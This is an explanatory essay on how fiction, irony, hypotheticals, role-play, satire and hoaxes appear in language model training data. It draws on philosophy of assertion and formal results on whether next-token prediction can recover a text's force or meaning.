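# Fiction, irony, role-play and other non-assertoric text in the training data of language models

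## What non-assertoric text is and how a language model meets it

Non-assertoric text is text whose declarative sentences the author does not put forward as true. Novels, satire, thought experiments, debate exercises and online role-play consist largely of it. Large language models learn from very large collections of writing that mix such text with news reports, textbooks and encyclopedias. Philosophers have studied the difference between asserting something and merely expressing it since the late nineteenth century. A language model that misses this difference may repeat something invented as fact.

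### Content and force

A newspaper reporter may write "A flood destroyed the city in 1911" in an account of the city's history to tell readers what happened. A novelist may open a chapter with the same words about a city that never existed. A satirist may use them to mock a mayor who blames current problems on the distant past. A philosopher may put them after the word "Suppose" and then ask what the state owes the survivors' descendants. A student debater may say them because she was assigned to argue that a flood, rather than a fire, destroyed the city. Someone on a role-play forum may write them as a ferryman who watched the water rise.

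The words mean the same in all six places. Philosophers call this shared meaning the content, and what the writer does with it (asserting, supposing, joking, pretending) the force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* credits the distinction to the German logician Gottlob Frege, who separated judging a thought to be true from merely entertaining it. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce drew it too, listing eleven things a person can do with a proposition without changing it, including denying, doubting, wishing and teaching it.

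Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, named this "the Frege point" and showed that ordinary reasoning depends on it. One example is the argument "If a flood destroyed the city, the archive is lost; a flood did destroy the city; so the archive is lost." The proposition that a flood destroyed the city appears first inside an "if" clause, where nobody asserts it, and then on its own, where the speaker does. The argument works only because the content stays the same while the force changes.

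Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, lists the obligations of assertion as rules. The speaker commits to the truth of the content, must be able to give evidence or reasons for it, must not be telling the hearer something obvious to them both, and commits to believing it. A reader can fault the newspaper reporter for breaking any of these rules, but not the novelist. To determine what an author has vouched for, Searle asks what would count as a mistake. A flood that never happened is a mistake in the reporter's article but not in the novel.

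### How the kinds differ

Searle holds that the novelist pretends to make assertions, with no intention to deceive. Most philosophers since have focused on the reader's role instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) reports that Kendall Walton treats a novel as a prop in a game of make-believe, while Gregory Currie treats it as an utterance whose author intends readers to imagine the content because they recognise that intention. The encyclopedia finds no consensus on which account is right, but on either one the novelist invites readers to imagine the flood without claiming that it happened.

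Whether a text is fiction does not depend on whether its sentences are true. A physics textbook with errors is still a textbook. If a historical novelist made up a flood and one had, by coincidence, happened just as described, the book would still be a novel. So even a reader with a perfect record of past events could not tell which texts are assertoric just by checking which sentences are true.

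Irony can leave a literal reader with the opposite of what the speaker believes, rather than with a made-up fact, as a novel would. The encyclopedia's entry on assertion gives the example "Switzerland is known for its aggressive foreign policy", whose speaker means the negation of the literal words. An ironist may still be making a sincere point, which is why a newspaper article that attacks a policy through relentless irony counts as non-fiction.

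In a hypothetical, the writer asks the reader to grant something for the sake of what follows. Often only one word marks the text as hypothetical. Geach observes that "if" can go in front of almost any assertoric sentence without changing its grammar or sound, so that a listener who misses the "if" may take the sentence for an assertion. In a long thought experiment, "suppose" may come several paragraphs before the sentence it governs.

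Role-play resembles a first-person novel. Searle says that when Conan Doyle writes as Dr Watson, he pretends to be Watson making assertions, rather than just pretending to make assertions himself. A forum member writing as a ferryman does the same, usually in reply to other people who are also in character.

Under Searle's rules, a debater must still give the audience evidence, and a brief full of invented sources would be a bad one. But the debater doesn't have to believe the conclusion, because everyone in the room knows that the organisers assigned the sides. Every line of a debate brief can therefore be accurate while the brief as a whole is a poor guide to what its author thinks, or to where the balance of evidence lies.

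Trolls are hard to classify. Searle distinguishes pretending to be Richard Nixon in a game of charades from pretending to be Nixon to get past the Secret Service. The troll's pretence is of the second, deceptive kind, since it fails if readers see through it. Whether it is also a lie depends on the troll's aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. It then describes a crime boss who tells a suspected police informant that there are no informants in his organisation. The boss does not expect the man to believe this, but wants him to think that the boss believes it. On the traditional definition, this is deception but not a lie. Many trolls similarly want strangers to think that somebody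 sincerely holds an outrageous view, and care little whether anyone adopts it. Trolls who do want readers to adopt the view are lying.

Lies and honest errors are both assertions. A liar presents the content as true and takes on the usual obligations, but breaks the rule that speakers should believe what they assert. Someone who is honestly mistaken follows that rule but says something false. A lie can even turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner sends his interrogators to a cemetery where he believes his comrade is not hiding, and the comrade is there. Lying differs from fiction in its force, not in how much is invented. In 1980 the journalist Janet Cooke published "Jimmy's World", a largely made-up article, in the *Washington Post*. She presented it as reporting, won a Pulitzer Prize for it and later returned the prize. A short-story writer could have invented as much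 without wronging anyone, because a short story is not presented as true.

A learner that identified force perfectly would avoid one source of error, but it would still pick up falsehoods, because liars and mistaken people make assertions too.

Fiction can also teach a language model about the real world, so a developer who removed every novel from the training data would lose useful information along with the invented events. Searle points out that the Sherlock Holmes stories are set in the real London, so Conan Doyle would have made a mistake if he had Holmes walk from Baker Street to Paddington by an impossible route. Historical novels have to get much of their setting roughly right. Some sentences in novels are plain assertions, such as Tolstoy's remark about happy families at the start of *Anna Karenina*. Fiction also teaches models about language. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026)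 found that adding novels to the training data of BERT, an early language model, improved its predictions of words such as "you" and "could", even in Wikipedia articles.

Serious discourse about fiction, as Searle calls it, is a further complication. "Watson got married" is true as a report of what happens in the stories and false as a claim about a real Victorian doctor. Plot summaries and fan encyclopedias consist largely of such sentences, often without the words "in the stories".

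### Next-token prediction

A language model receives all of this text as sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Training begins by splitting each document into tokens, so the flood sentence might become "A", "flood", "destroyed", "the", "city", "in", "1911" and a full stop.

At each position the model takes in the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for", after which their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The training program then compares the prediction with the token that actually comes next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the model gave "1911" a probability of 0.02,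 the loss at that position is about 3.9 (using natural logarithms). Had the probability been 0.5, the loss would have been about 0.7, and certainty would have brought it to zero. For a text of T tokens the average loss is

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where xₜ is the token at position t and θ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. The program works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Then it takes another batch of text and does the same again.

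No one marks any sentence as sincere in this procedure. The correct answers come from the text itself. In the small open-source implementation described in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), the target sequence is the input sequence shifted by one token. The standard formula also gives every token position the same weight. *ReMiT* (2026), a paper on improving the later part of training, criticises this with regard to tokens that matter for reasoning, but the equal weighting also means that "1911" in the novel counts as much as "1911" in the newspaper.

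*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) defines the empirical next-token distribution as the share of a string's occurrences in the training data that are followed by each token. For a string that recurs, this procedure pushes the model's probabilities towards those shares, because matching them gives the lowest loss. Suppose that "A flood destroyed the city in" opened ten documents, seven of them copies of a novel that continues with "1911" and three of them newspaper reports that continue with "1913". The best prediction would be 0.7 for "1911" and 0.3 for "1913". The reporters are answerable for their date, but this doesn't affect the best prediction, which depends only on the frequencies.

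The example is artificial because the model normally conditions on everything earlier in the document, and a title page or a newspaper dateline would distinguish the two cases. A model that uses such cues predicts better, so the loss rewards sensitivity to the kind of text, but only as far as this helps predict the next token.

### Stages of training, and reading without training

Developers apply the procedure in stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest, produces a base model. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes midtraining as an intermediate phase on more specialised data, such as code, mathematics and examples of instructions with responses. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Much of post-training is finetuning, the general word for training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of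 texts.

Most companies keep the details private. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published theirs in full, including the data, in *Olmo 3*. They pretrained their base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtrained them on 100 billion. They then used another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the size of the model, to train the models to handle long documents. Post-training had three steps: supervised finetuning on example responses, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for responses that pass a check. The whole process took about 56 days for the larger model, including about 47 for the base model.

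Developers choose the documents the model learns from, and Ettinger and colleagues repeated higher-quality ones more often. But higher-quality text isn't necessarily sincere, since a good novel may be better written than most news reports.

A model can also take in text without training, when a user pastes it into the prompt. Jurafsky and Martin stress that prompting changes only the context and the activations (the temporary values that the network computes while it runs), not the weights. If a user pastes in the novel and asks about the flood, the title page is in the context too. But if a developer trains the model on the novel, what remains is many small changes to the weights, which may reflect the flood but not its link to the title page. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts this kind of loss on philosophical grounds, arguing that training on text should preserve the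 statistical patterns of a practice more consistently than it preserves who said something and where it came from.

People seem to manage this separation from early childhood. One popular theory in psychology, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fiction, holds that people engaged in make-believe keep a "pretend" model of events apart from their model of how things really are. Next-token training does not build in this separation. If a language model has one, it developed because it helped the model predict text or because post-training encouraged it.

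The first question is whether a learner that receives only the words can recover their force. Geach's rule of thumb is that a free-standing declarative sentence in a non-fiction work is presumably an assertion, but readers can apply it only if they already know that the work is non-fiction.

The second question is what the model later asserts if it cannot recover the force of its training text. A model may not assert anything in the strict sense. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* argues that a language model inherits the products of human testimony without the standing of a witness, since it takes no responsibility for what it produces. The paper also discusses Ruyant's (2026) proposal that chatbot outputs are props in a game of make-believe, though Ruyant grants that people turn those outputs into emails, dissertations and news. Someone who wants to know what happened to the city in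 1911 and asks a chatbot will probably read a plain declarative answer as an assertion, whatever the force of the text it came from.

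## Whether anything in a text can show that it is meant as true

### Frege's sign and Davidson's actor

In 1879 Frege published a logical notation that let writers mark what they were asserting. A horizontal line in front of a formula presented its content for consideration. Adding a short vertical stroke at the left end of the line, to make ⊢, meant that the writer asserted it. Frege held that ordinary language has no word or sign whose only function is to mark assertion. If it had one, and people used it only when they were asserting something, a language model could use that single token to distinguish a reporter's account of a flood from a novelist's.

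The philosopher Donald Davidson thought a sign marking sentences as assertions would be useless. Davidson (1997), in *Komunikacja i konwencje*, the Polish translation of "Communication and Convention", imagines an actor in a play with a fire scene. To imitate a real warning convincingly, the actor shouts "Fire!" and tells everyone to look at the smoke. Then a real fire breaks out, and the actor shouts the same words at the audience in vain. An assertion sign would not help, because the actor would have been using it since the scene began.

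Davidson rejects the suggestion that the theatre supplies the missing sign through a convention that nothing an actor says on stage counts as an assertion. If there were such a convention, he argues, somebody could put it into a symbol too, and no actor or director would use the symbol.

Davidson was arguing against the British philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that by general convention hearers take a declarative sentence, outside special contexts, as an attempt to say something true. Davidson accepted that people who assert something represent themselves as believing it. But he argued that this is part of what asserting is, and gives hearers no sign that someone is making an assertion. He also argued that there could be no sign of sincerity, because every liar would use it.

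A liar would use Frege's assertion sign correctly, because a lie is an assertion. But actors, jokers and storytellers would also use it, without asserting anything, so the sign could not show that a sentence was being asserted.

The wording of a sworn affidavit does not by itself show that it is meant as true, since a crime novelist can print a full affidavit without any risk. Courts punish false statements in a real affidavit because somebody signed it before an official, which is an event outside the text. In *Assertion and Convention*, Green distinguishes whether languages have an assertion sign from whether they could have one and whether they should. Affidavits suggest that something close to such a sign can work inside an institution, as long as readers know that the document really passed through it.

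The nearest thing to an assertion sign in everyday language is the declarative sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the indicative mood, the verb form of such sentences, as an example of the surface properties by which competent speakers recognise assertions. But an assertion can also be phrased as a question, as in "Is not Switzerland a peace-loving nation?" Declarative sentences can also do something other than assert. "Electric light is burning", from the opening of a play by John Galsworthy, has the form of a report, but Searle compares the text of a play to a recipe for baking a cake, and on that view the sentence is an instruction for staging the scene.

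In *Moods and Performances* (1979), Davidson gives grammatical mood a smaller role. On this account, an imperative sentence carries a label that marks it, truly or falsely, as a command. Someone who says "Eat your aubergine" as a joke still uses the label with its usual meaning. Berthelsen objects, in *Davidson on Explicit Performatives and Mood-setters*, that this account takes force for granted and so only moves the problem into the "mood-setter", the element that does the labelling. Even if Berthelsen is right, anyone can still use the label without meaning it.

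Davidson concludes that people can use a sentence with a given literal meaning for any purpose, a thesis he calls the autonomy of meaning. He also doubts that a child could learn a language from honest assertions alone, because children learn so much of it from games, stories and pretence. If so, a learner can understand sentences well without having sorted assertions from other uses, and a language model's fluency is no evidence that it has done so.

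### What makes a text fiction

Searle reached a similar conclusion by comparing two passages he chose at random. One was a *New York Times* report that a group of officials had rejected President Nixon's idea for reducing property taxes. The other was the opening of Iris Murdoch's novel *The Red and the Green*, in which a second lieutenant potters in a garden near Dublin in April 1916. Both authors write literally. Searle argues that if words had special meanings in novels, readers would have to relearn the language to follow a novel.

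On Searle's account, Murdoch pretends to make assertions, and nobody can pretend without intending to. It is therefore her intention that makes the book fiction, and "no textual property, syntactical or semantic" could make it so. Her pretence depends on conventions that suspend the usual ties between words and the world. These conventions are not rules of meaning, so someone could know English perfectly without knowing them. Searle says fiction would look like mere lying to that reader.

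Readers also need to know how far the suspension goes. Searle describes a contract between author and reader that varies with the genre. Under that contract, Billy Pilgrim, the hero of Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse-Five*, can travel to an invisible planet in a microsecond, but the same trip would not be allowed in a Sherlock Holmes story.

Some philosophers reject Searle's account and hold that novelists perform a distinct speech act, on a par with assertion. *Predelli on Fictional Discourse* defends this view. The dispute makes little difference here, because on both accounts a novelist and a reporter can write the same sentence while only the reporter asserts it.

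In *Truth in fiction*, the philosopher David Lewis (1978) analyses statements such as "In the Holmes stories, Watson married" through possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. On his account, something is true in a story if it is true in certain worlds where somebody tells that story as known fact. These are the worlds that differ least from the actual world, or from the world as the author's community believed it to be. The analysis thus assumes that somebody could tell the same story as honest testimony. Nothing in the wording would then distinguish the testimony from the fiction.

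Lewis (1983) added in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* that while storytellers pretend to pass on historical information, audiences pretend to learn it, combining several sources as real students of history do. A listener may rely partly on stories about other dragons to conclude that the dragon Scrulch breathes fire. Audiences can even use newspapers as sources in this pretence, although they really do trust the newspapers.

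Sometimes readers must also know how many layers of pretence there are. Lewis discusses a song whose singer plays Ugly Dave, a one-eyed stockman who boasts of being the best at everything. The audience must understand that Dave is lying within the song. A listener who noticed only that the singer was pretending would conclude that, in the song, Dave really is that good. Lewis admits he cannot explain how pretending to pretend differs from simply pretending.

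Recognising a work as fiction does not tell readers which of its claims they can rely on. Lewis imagines an insider's political exposé with characters called "Nicksen" and "Hague". Readers can learn the truth from it if they know that the author is well informed and share an understanding that the story keeps to the facts. The same understanding lets a mistaken or malicious author spread errors. *Fictions that don't tell the truth* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024) defends the view that such an author misleads readers but does not lie.

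### Irony

Clark and Gerrig argue in *On the pretense theory of irony* (1984) that an ironist pretends to be an injudicious person speaking to an uninitiated audience. A satirist who mocks a mayor's excuses by blaming today's problems on the 1911 flood, for example, plays an official foolish enough to offer that excuse to citizens gullible enough to accept it. Readers have to recognise the pretence to see what the satirist thinks of such officials, such citizens and the excuse. To recognise it, they need to know enough about the satirist to doubt that the foolishness is genuine.

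Sperber and Wilson (1981), in *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction*, explain irony by the difference between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes that "Boston" has six letters mentions the word without talking about the city. On this theory, an ironist mentions a thought to express an attitude towards it. For example, a satirist might echo a mayor's excuse to show contempt for it. To see the irony, readers need to know that the mayor made the excuse.

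Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984), in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*, compared two theories of irony. According to the mention theory, an ironist echoes an earlier remark or thought. According to the traditional theory, an ironist means the opposite of the literal words, and there need be nothing to echo. The results of a reading comprehension test, which compared the theories' predictions about when people perceive irony, favoured the mention theory. If it is right, part of the evidence for irony often lies outside the ironic sentence. It may be earlier in the same forum thread, in a speech printed in last week's newspaper, or in a conversation that nobody wrote down.

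Popa-Wyatt (2014) notes that the pretence and echoic theories both explain ironic meaning as the expression of an attitude. A reader therefore can't interpret irony just by negating each ironic sentence. The satirist, for example, isn't denying that there was a flood. Mazzarella (2023) argues that understanding irony takes vigilance towards the content, the ironic speaker and the source of the irony. Someone who has only an unsigned sentence can assess the content but has little evidence about the speaker or the source.

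### Guarantees and evidence

Davidson and Searle give good reasons to think that no mark in a text guarantees its force. Force might still be learnable from text, because learners can pick up things that no mark guarantees. For example, a banknote is genuine because a central bank issued it, so even a perfect copy would be a forgery. Shopkeepers can still usually tell which notes are real by checking watermarks.

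The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the corresponding distinction for assertion, between deep properties, which make something an assertion, and surface properties, which people use to recognise one. Searle's argument about intention concerns the deep properties of fiction. It does not settle how well a reader could recognise fiction from its surface properties.

Searle's own examples suggest that a reader could often tell from a text whether it is meant as true. The newspaper passage begins with a place and a date, while Murdoch's begins with the unspoken thoughts of a man in his garden, which a reporter could rarely know. Neither cue is infallible. Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood*, which Searle counts as non-fiction, reads in many places like a novel. Still, a reader who relied on such cues would be right far more often than wrong, and programs that sort fiction from non-fiction depend on them.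 Davidson grants that people often make clear that they are asserting, promising or ordering, and denies only that conventions explain how they succeed.

People have cues that a language model lacks in pretraining. A theatre audience can see the stage, and a friend can hear the tone of a joke. Some of these cues have written equivalents, such as a cast list, a chapter heading or a laughing emoji. Without them, a model that has only the text has less evidence than the original audience had about whether a statement was meant as true.

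### Imitations

The sceptical argument is much stronger when writers deliberately copy the cues of sincere text. Watson, as narrator, refers to "a combination of events, into which I need not enter" and declines to name a university town. A real memoirist protecting somebody's privacy might write the same way. Bram Stoker's *Dracula* consists of diaries, letters, telegrams and newspaper cuttings. If someone copied one cutting alone onto a web page, it would look much like any other old news report.

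Deadpan satire also copies the cues of sincere writing, but its author wants at least some readers to notice the irony. Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, published anonymously in 1729, is written as an economic pamphlet, with calculations, and recommends that poor Irish families sell their children as food. The best evidence of irony is the proposal itself, since hardly anyone would make it seriously. A satirist who mocks a policy by proposing something slightly worse gives readers much weaker evidence, particularly if other people sincerely support the worse proposal.

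Hoaxers try to remove any sign that a text is not sincere. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published a parody of academic writing about science in the journal *Social Text*, whose editors took it for a sincere article. The article's words did not change when he revealed the hoax in another magazine, and most people who now know it is a hoax learned this from other texts. Many other hoaxes are lies, and therefore assertions.

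A perfect imitation of a sincere text has exactly the same words, so no method that examines only the words can tell the two apart. More training or a better model would not change this. But most imitations are imperfect, so in practice the difficulty depends on how carefully the writers worked and how common close imitations are.

### Comments by other writers

A sceptic can also argue that even plentiful cues don't show which texts are meant as true. A learner might notice that datelines go with one style of writing and reports of people's unspoken thoughts with another, and so sort a library perfectly into two piles. The sorting alone would not show which pile held the books whose authors vouched for what they wrote. Children can learn the difference from what happens around them. When a parent announces that dinner is ready, there is food on the table, and when the same parent reads aloud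 about a dragon, nobody looks for one. A model that learns only from text cannot observe such events.

A language model's training data does include other people's writing about the books. Librarians catalogue Murdoch's book as fiction, reviewers discuss it as a novel, and forum users reply that a post made them laugh. Much of this is serious discourse about fiction and consists of ordinary assertions that anyone can check against the books. So even if no text shows its own force, a large collection contains many explicit statements about the force of its texts.

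But these comments are also text, and nothing guarantees that they are meant as true either. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem published *A Perfect Vacuum*, a collection of reviews of books that do not exist. Sherlock Holmes enthusiasts write mock-scholarly essays that treat Watson as a historian, which is the sort of game Lewis describes. A forum reply such as "What an inspiring true story" may be sincere or mocking. If a reader needed a second comment to confirm that the first was sincere, the second would need a third, and so on. Even sincere comments can be wrong. According to Searle, the author decides whether a work is fiction, so a reviewer who calls it a novel is reporting someone else's intention and may be mistaken.

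The regress rules out certainty, but the comments can still be good evidence. Anyone can write one fake review, but a reader who takes *The Red and the Green* to be fiction would be wrong only if its publisher, its reviewers, librarians in many countries and Murdoch's obituarists had all made the same mistake or joined in the same pretence.

A sceptic could suppose that novels are the true record and that catalogues and obituaries are make-believe. The best reply relies on who writes about an event, not on any writer's word. An insurer, a council clerk and a journalist in the next city may all write about a real flood without having read one another's work, whereas a novelist's flood appears in the novel and in the writing of people who know the novel. This difference gives a learner some reason to treat the catalogues and obituaries, rather than the novels, as the record of a shared world.

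Lewis's dragons show a weakness in this reply. Many storytellers agree that dragons breathe fire, and most of them never copied one another directly. They agree because they draw on the same tradition. A learner that counted agreement as corroboration would need a way to tell separate witnesses of one event from separate contributors to one body of stories, such as myths, urban legends or a long-running online fiction project.

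Comments also help only if a reader can connect them to the text. A library catalogue identifies a book by its title and author, but someone who posts a page of the book online may leave out both. The learner then has to recognise the passage, or at least the characters, to use the catalogue entry. Famous works are easier to connect to comments because many people quote and name them in the same document. Critics have been explaining Swift's pamphlet for almost three centuries, while a short story on a small forum may have no replies. Until someone exposes a hoax, most people who comment on it probably believe it.

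## What a learner can infer from the statistics of text alone

### Force as a hidden variable

An unsigned passage about a flood could come from a news report, a novel or a satirical column. A reader who can't tell which may still know roughly how likely each one is and how each would go on. A language model can combine the same two kinds of information to predict the next words. The kind of source is then a hidden variable, the statistical term for something that affects the data without appearing in it:

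P(next text | context) = Σₖ P(k | context) × P(next text | context, k)

Here k runs over the kinds of source. P(k | context) is the probability that the context came from a source of kind k, and P(next text | context, k) is the probability that such a source would continue with that text. The kind of source is evidence about force, since reporters mostly assert what they write and novelists mostly don't. By Bayes' rule, P(k | context) is proportional to P(k) × P(context | k), the frequency of that kind of source multiplied by the probability that it would produce the context.

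Training does not give the model the value of k, but it favours estimating k well because that improves prediction. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) argue that a model must infer a hidden concept behind a whole document to continue it coherently. They prove that a model can apply the same inference to examples in a prompt, in a simplified setting where the training documents come from a mixture of random processes called hidden Markov models.

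Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that language models sometimes infer authors' beliefs and goals for the same reason. Suppose a text begins by claiming that there is good evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To predict what follows, a model has to estimate what else someone with this belief would say, even though the belief is rare and presumably false.

Andreas illustrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and a third believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes, without naming the author. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's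 starting state to the average for one type of author, the network produced that type's propositions 89% of the time.

So a learner can sort authors whom nobody has labelled. But the experiment doesn't show that it can tell which authors are right, because nothing in the setup made either set of propositions true. All the authors were also sincere. In Andreas's model of real writing, people have beliefs and desires, form an intention to communicate, and write accordingly. A reporter and a novelist could agree on everything that happened in a city and differ only in what they intend, so a learner would need to infer the intention as well.

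Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes a network that other researchers trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a reviewer's star rating was high or low, although the network never saw ratings during training. However, praise and complaint affect the wording of most reviews, whereas a deadpan satirist tries to write just like a sincere author.

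How much a model gains from tracking a hidden variable depends on how evenly the data divides. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, calculated this for texts that each make two claims. Both claims are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random. A learner that uses the first claim to judge whether the text is reliable can predict the second one better. When there are very many possible claims, the gain is the binary entropy of ρ:

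H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

Knowing whether a text is reliable gives a learner one bit of information if half the texts are reliable, but only about 0.08 bits if 99% are. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on data that was 99% reliable, it memorised the correct claims within about 1,000 batches but only began to separate reliable from unreliable texts after about 7,500. A learner may likewise be slow to learn to recognise a rare kind of source, such as satire.

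Ravfogel and colleagues also tested a real model, Llama 3 8B, and found it about 4.5 times less likely to complete a factual statement correctly after two false sentences than after two true ones. The model evidently used the earlier sentences to estimate how reliable the text was. This fits the persona hypothesis, under which models group speakers by style and reliability. But in the theory, a "true" claim is just the claim about its subject that appears most often in the training data. If a popular novel's version of an event appeared more often than the newspapers' version, the novel's version would count as true.

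### Two illustrations

The numbers in these examples are invented.

Suppose the training data contains 100 passages about a flood. Ninety are from novels and affirm that it happened, and ten are from news reports and deny it. If a user asks whether the flood happened, a learner that does not distinguish assertion from fiction answers in proportion to the passages, so it says yes with probability 0.9.

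Another learner keeps track of sources, and takes a plain question to belong to non-fiction with probability 0.95. Its probability of answering yes is

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

Even ninety thousand passages in novels would no longer change the answer, unless they changed how the learner classified the question.

The answer now depends on the 0.95, which the learner has to estimate from where similar questions appeared in its training data. If it gave non-fiction a probability of only 0.5, it would say yes half the time. Some plain questions are about fiction. For example, someone who asks whether Watson married usually wants to know what happens in the stories. The calculation also relies on the ten denials, because without them the learner would have no non-fiction answers from which to estimate the 0.

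For a second example, suppose that satire makes up 1% of articles, and that a certain cue, such as an absurd quotation in the headline, appears in half of satirical articles and 1% of sincere ones. Out of 10,000 articles, 100 are satirical, and 50 of those have the cue. Of the 9,900 sincere articles, 99 have it. The chance that an article with the cue is satirical is therefore 50/149, or about 34%. Although the cue is 50 times more likely in satire, the best prediction still gives about two-thirds of the weight to the article being sincere.

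A second, independent cue of the same strength would raise the chance to 96%. But real cues are often not independent. A tabloid that prints one absurd but genuine quotation will probably print others. And half of the satirical articles in the example lack the cue. An article without it has only about a 0.5% chance of being satirical, so a learner that relied on this cue would take almost all of those satirical articles as sincere.

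Context can help more than another cue. If the page names a magazine in which half the articles are satirical, the chance of satire given the same quotation rises from 34% to 98%. But a learner gets its starting probabilities from its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, in an account of learning from prompts, that a model that has learned to make optimal predictions for its training mixture also inherits that mixture's assumptions. If satire is more common in what users ask about than in the training data, the model will recognise it less often than it should.

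### What assertions reveal about meaning

In both examples the learner already understands the sentences well enough to know that a report contradicts a novel. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. One reply is that some text contains evidence of what other text means. Programmers often write checks such as "assert x == 3", which stop the program with an error if x is not 3. These checks usually pass, so a learner that saw enough of them might work out what the rest of the code does.

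Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied an idealised version of this evidence. Their learner can ask an oracle, an imaginary device that is always correct, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner succeeds if it can represent each expression so that a second program, without the oracle, can tell which expressions have the same value in any given context.

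They proved that this is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it can appear, as "2 + 6" does in arithmetic. The learner tests all possible strings in a fixed order until the oracle confirms that one equals the target. It then represents the target by that string's position in the order, so two expressions receive the same number exactly when they have the same value.

If values depend on context, the learner can fail no matter how many questions it asks. To show this, Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of small programming languages, each with its own secret number m, which may be infinite. A function in each language checks whether a given number n is smaller than m. If m is infinite, the function always returns "True". But after finitely many questions, the learner has only tried values of n up to some maximum, and it would have received the same answers if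 m were one more than that maximum. It therefore can't know whether the function and the word "True" are equivalent. This problem arises only because n is unlimited. If n had an upper limit, a short search would show whether the two are equivalent.

The paper makes no strong claims about natural languages, but fiction undermines the assumptions behind even its positive result. Ordinary text can stand in for the oracle only to the extent that people tend to write true sentences. A novelist's declarative sentences look like answers about the world, but they are sometimes made up, and a learner that relied on them would be misled. Irony would often give it the opposite of the right answer. Fiction also makes truth depend on context, as with Watson's marriage. To use assertions as evidence of meaning, the learner would first have to identify which sentences were assertions.

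### Entailment from cooperative speakers

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, obtained a more positive result without an oracle. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every possible world where x is true. For example, "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat". They asked whether a model that had learned the exact probability of every text would contain enough information to determine which sentences entail which.

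They treat a collection of texts as the work of many speakers with different beliefs. The probability of a text z is an average over these beliefs,

p(z) = Σ_w p(w) × p(z | w)

where w is a speaker's complete picture of the world. This is the hidden-variable sum again, with beliefs in place of kinds of source.

In the simplest version, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Anyone who has just said x believes x. If x entails y, they also believe y, so they are as likely to say y next as to repeat x. If x doesn't entail y, some speakers who say x don't believe y and will never say it. So x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx), where p(xy) is the probability of x followed by y.

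Real people don't choose truths at random. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore define "Gricean" speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who balance how much a sentence tells the listener against the cost of saying it, such as its length. For these speakers the test becomes

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. Each side compares adding y with stopping. Saying y twice tells the listener nothing new, so if the two sides are equal, saying y after x should tell the listener nothing new either. In a later erratum, they noted that the two sides can also be nearly equal when y almost contradicts x, so the test can give false positives for rare pairs of sentences.

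The theorem concerns an ideal model, and counting sentences is not a practical substitute for one. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that the test would need about 10 billion training sentences, roughly as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3, to work on four-word sentences. For ten-word sentences, it would need about 10 million times as many.

The speakers must believe what they say but can be wrong, so even under these assumptions, the test reveals only relations between sentences. It could show that if a flood destroyed the city, the archive is lost, but not whether there was a flood.

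A consistent novel fits the theory surprisingly well. The paper uses a poem in the voice of the semi-legendary Viking hero Ragnar Loðbrók as an example, and treats Ragnar as a speaker with his own picture of the world, just as it treats a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker. A novel's narrator can likewise count as an honest speaker describing another world, much as in Lewis's analysis of stories. A learner can still recover entailment relations from such text, but it can't distinguish fiction from testimony, because nothing in the average marks any of the worlds as the actual one.

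Other non-assertoric text violates the theory's assumptions outright. In the theory, a text describes the worlds in which all its sentences are true, so a novel whose characters contradict each other describes no world. An ironist mixes sentences they believe with sentences they think are false. A philosopher who writes "Suppose" starts describing a different world partway through the text, but the theory allows only one world per text.

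Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also proved, without assuming that speakers are Gricean, that some rule for recovering entailment exists if differences in meaning always affect the probabilities of texts. But the proof doesn't provide the rule, and it might be one that no computer could apply.

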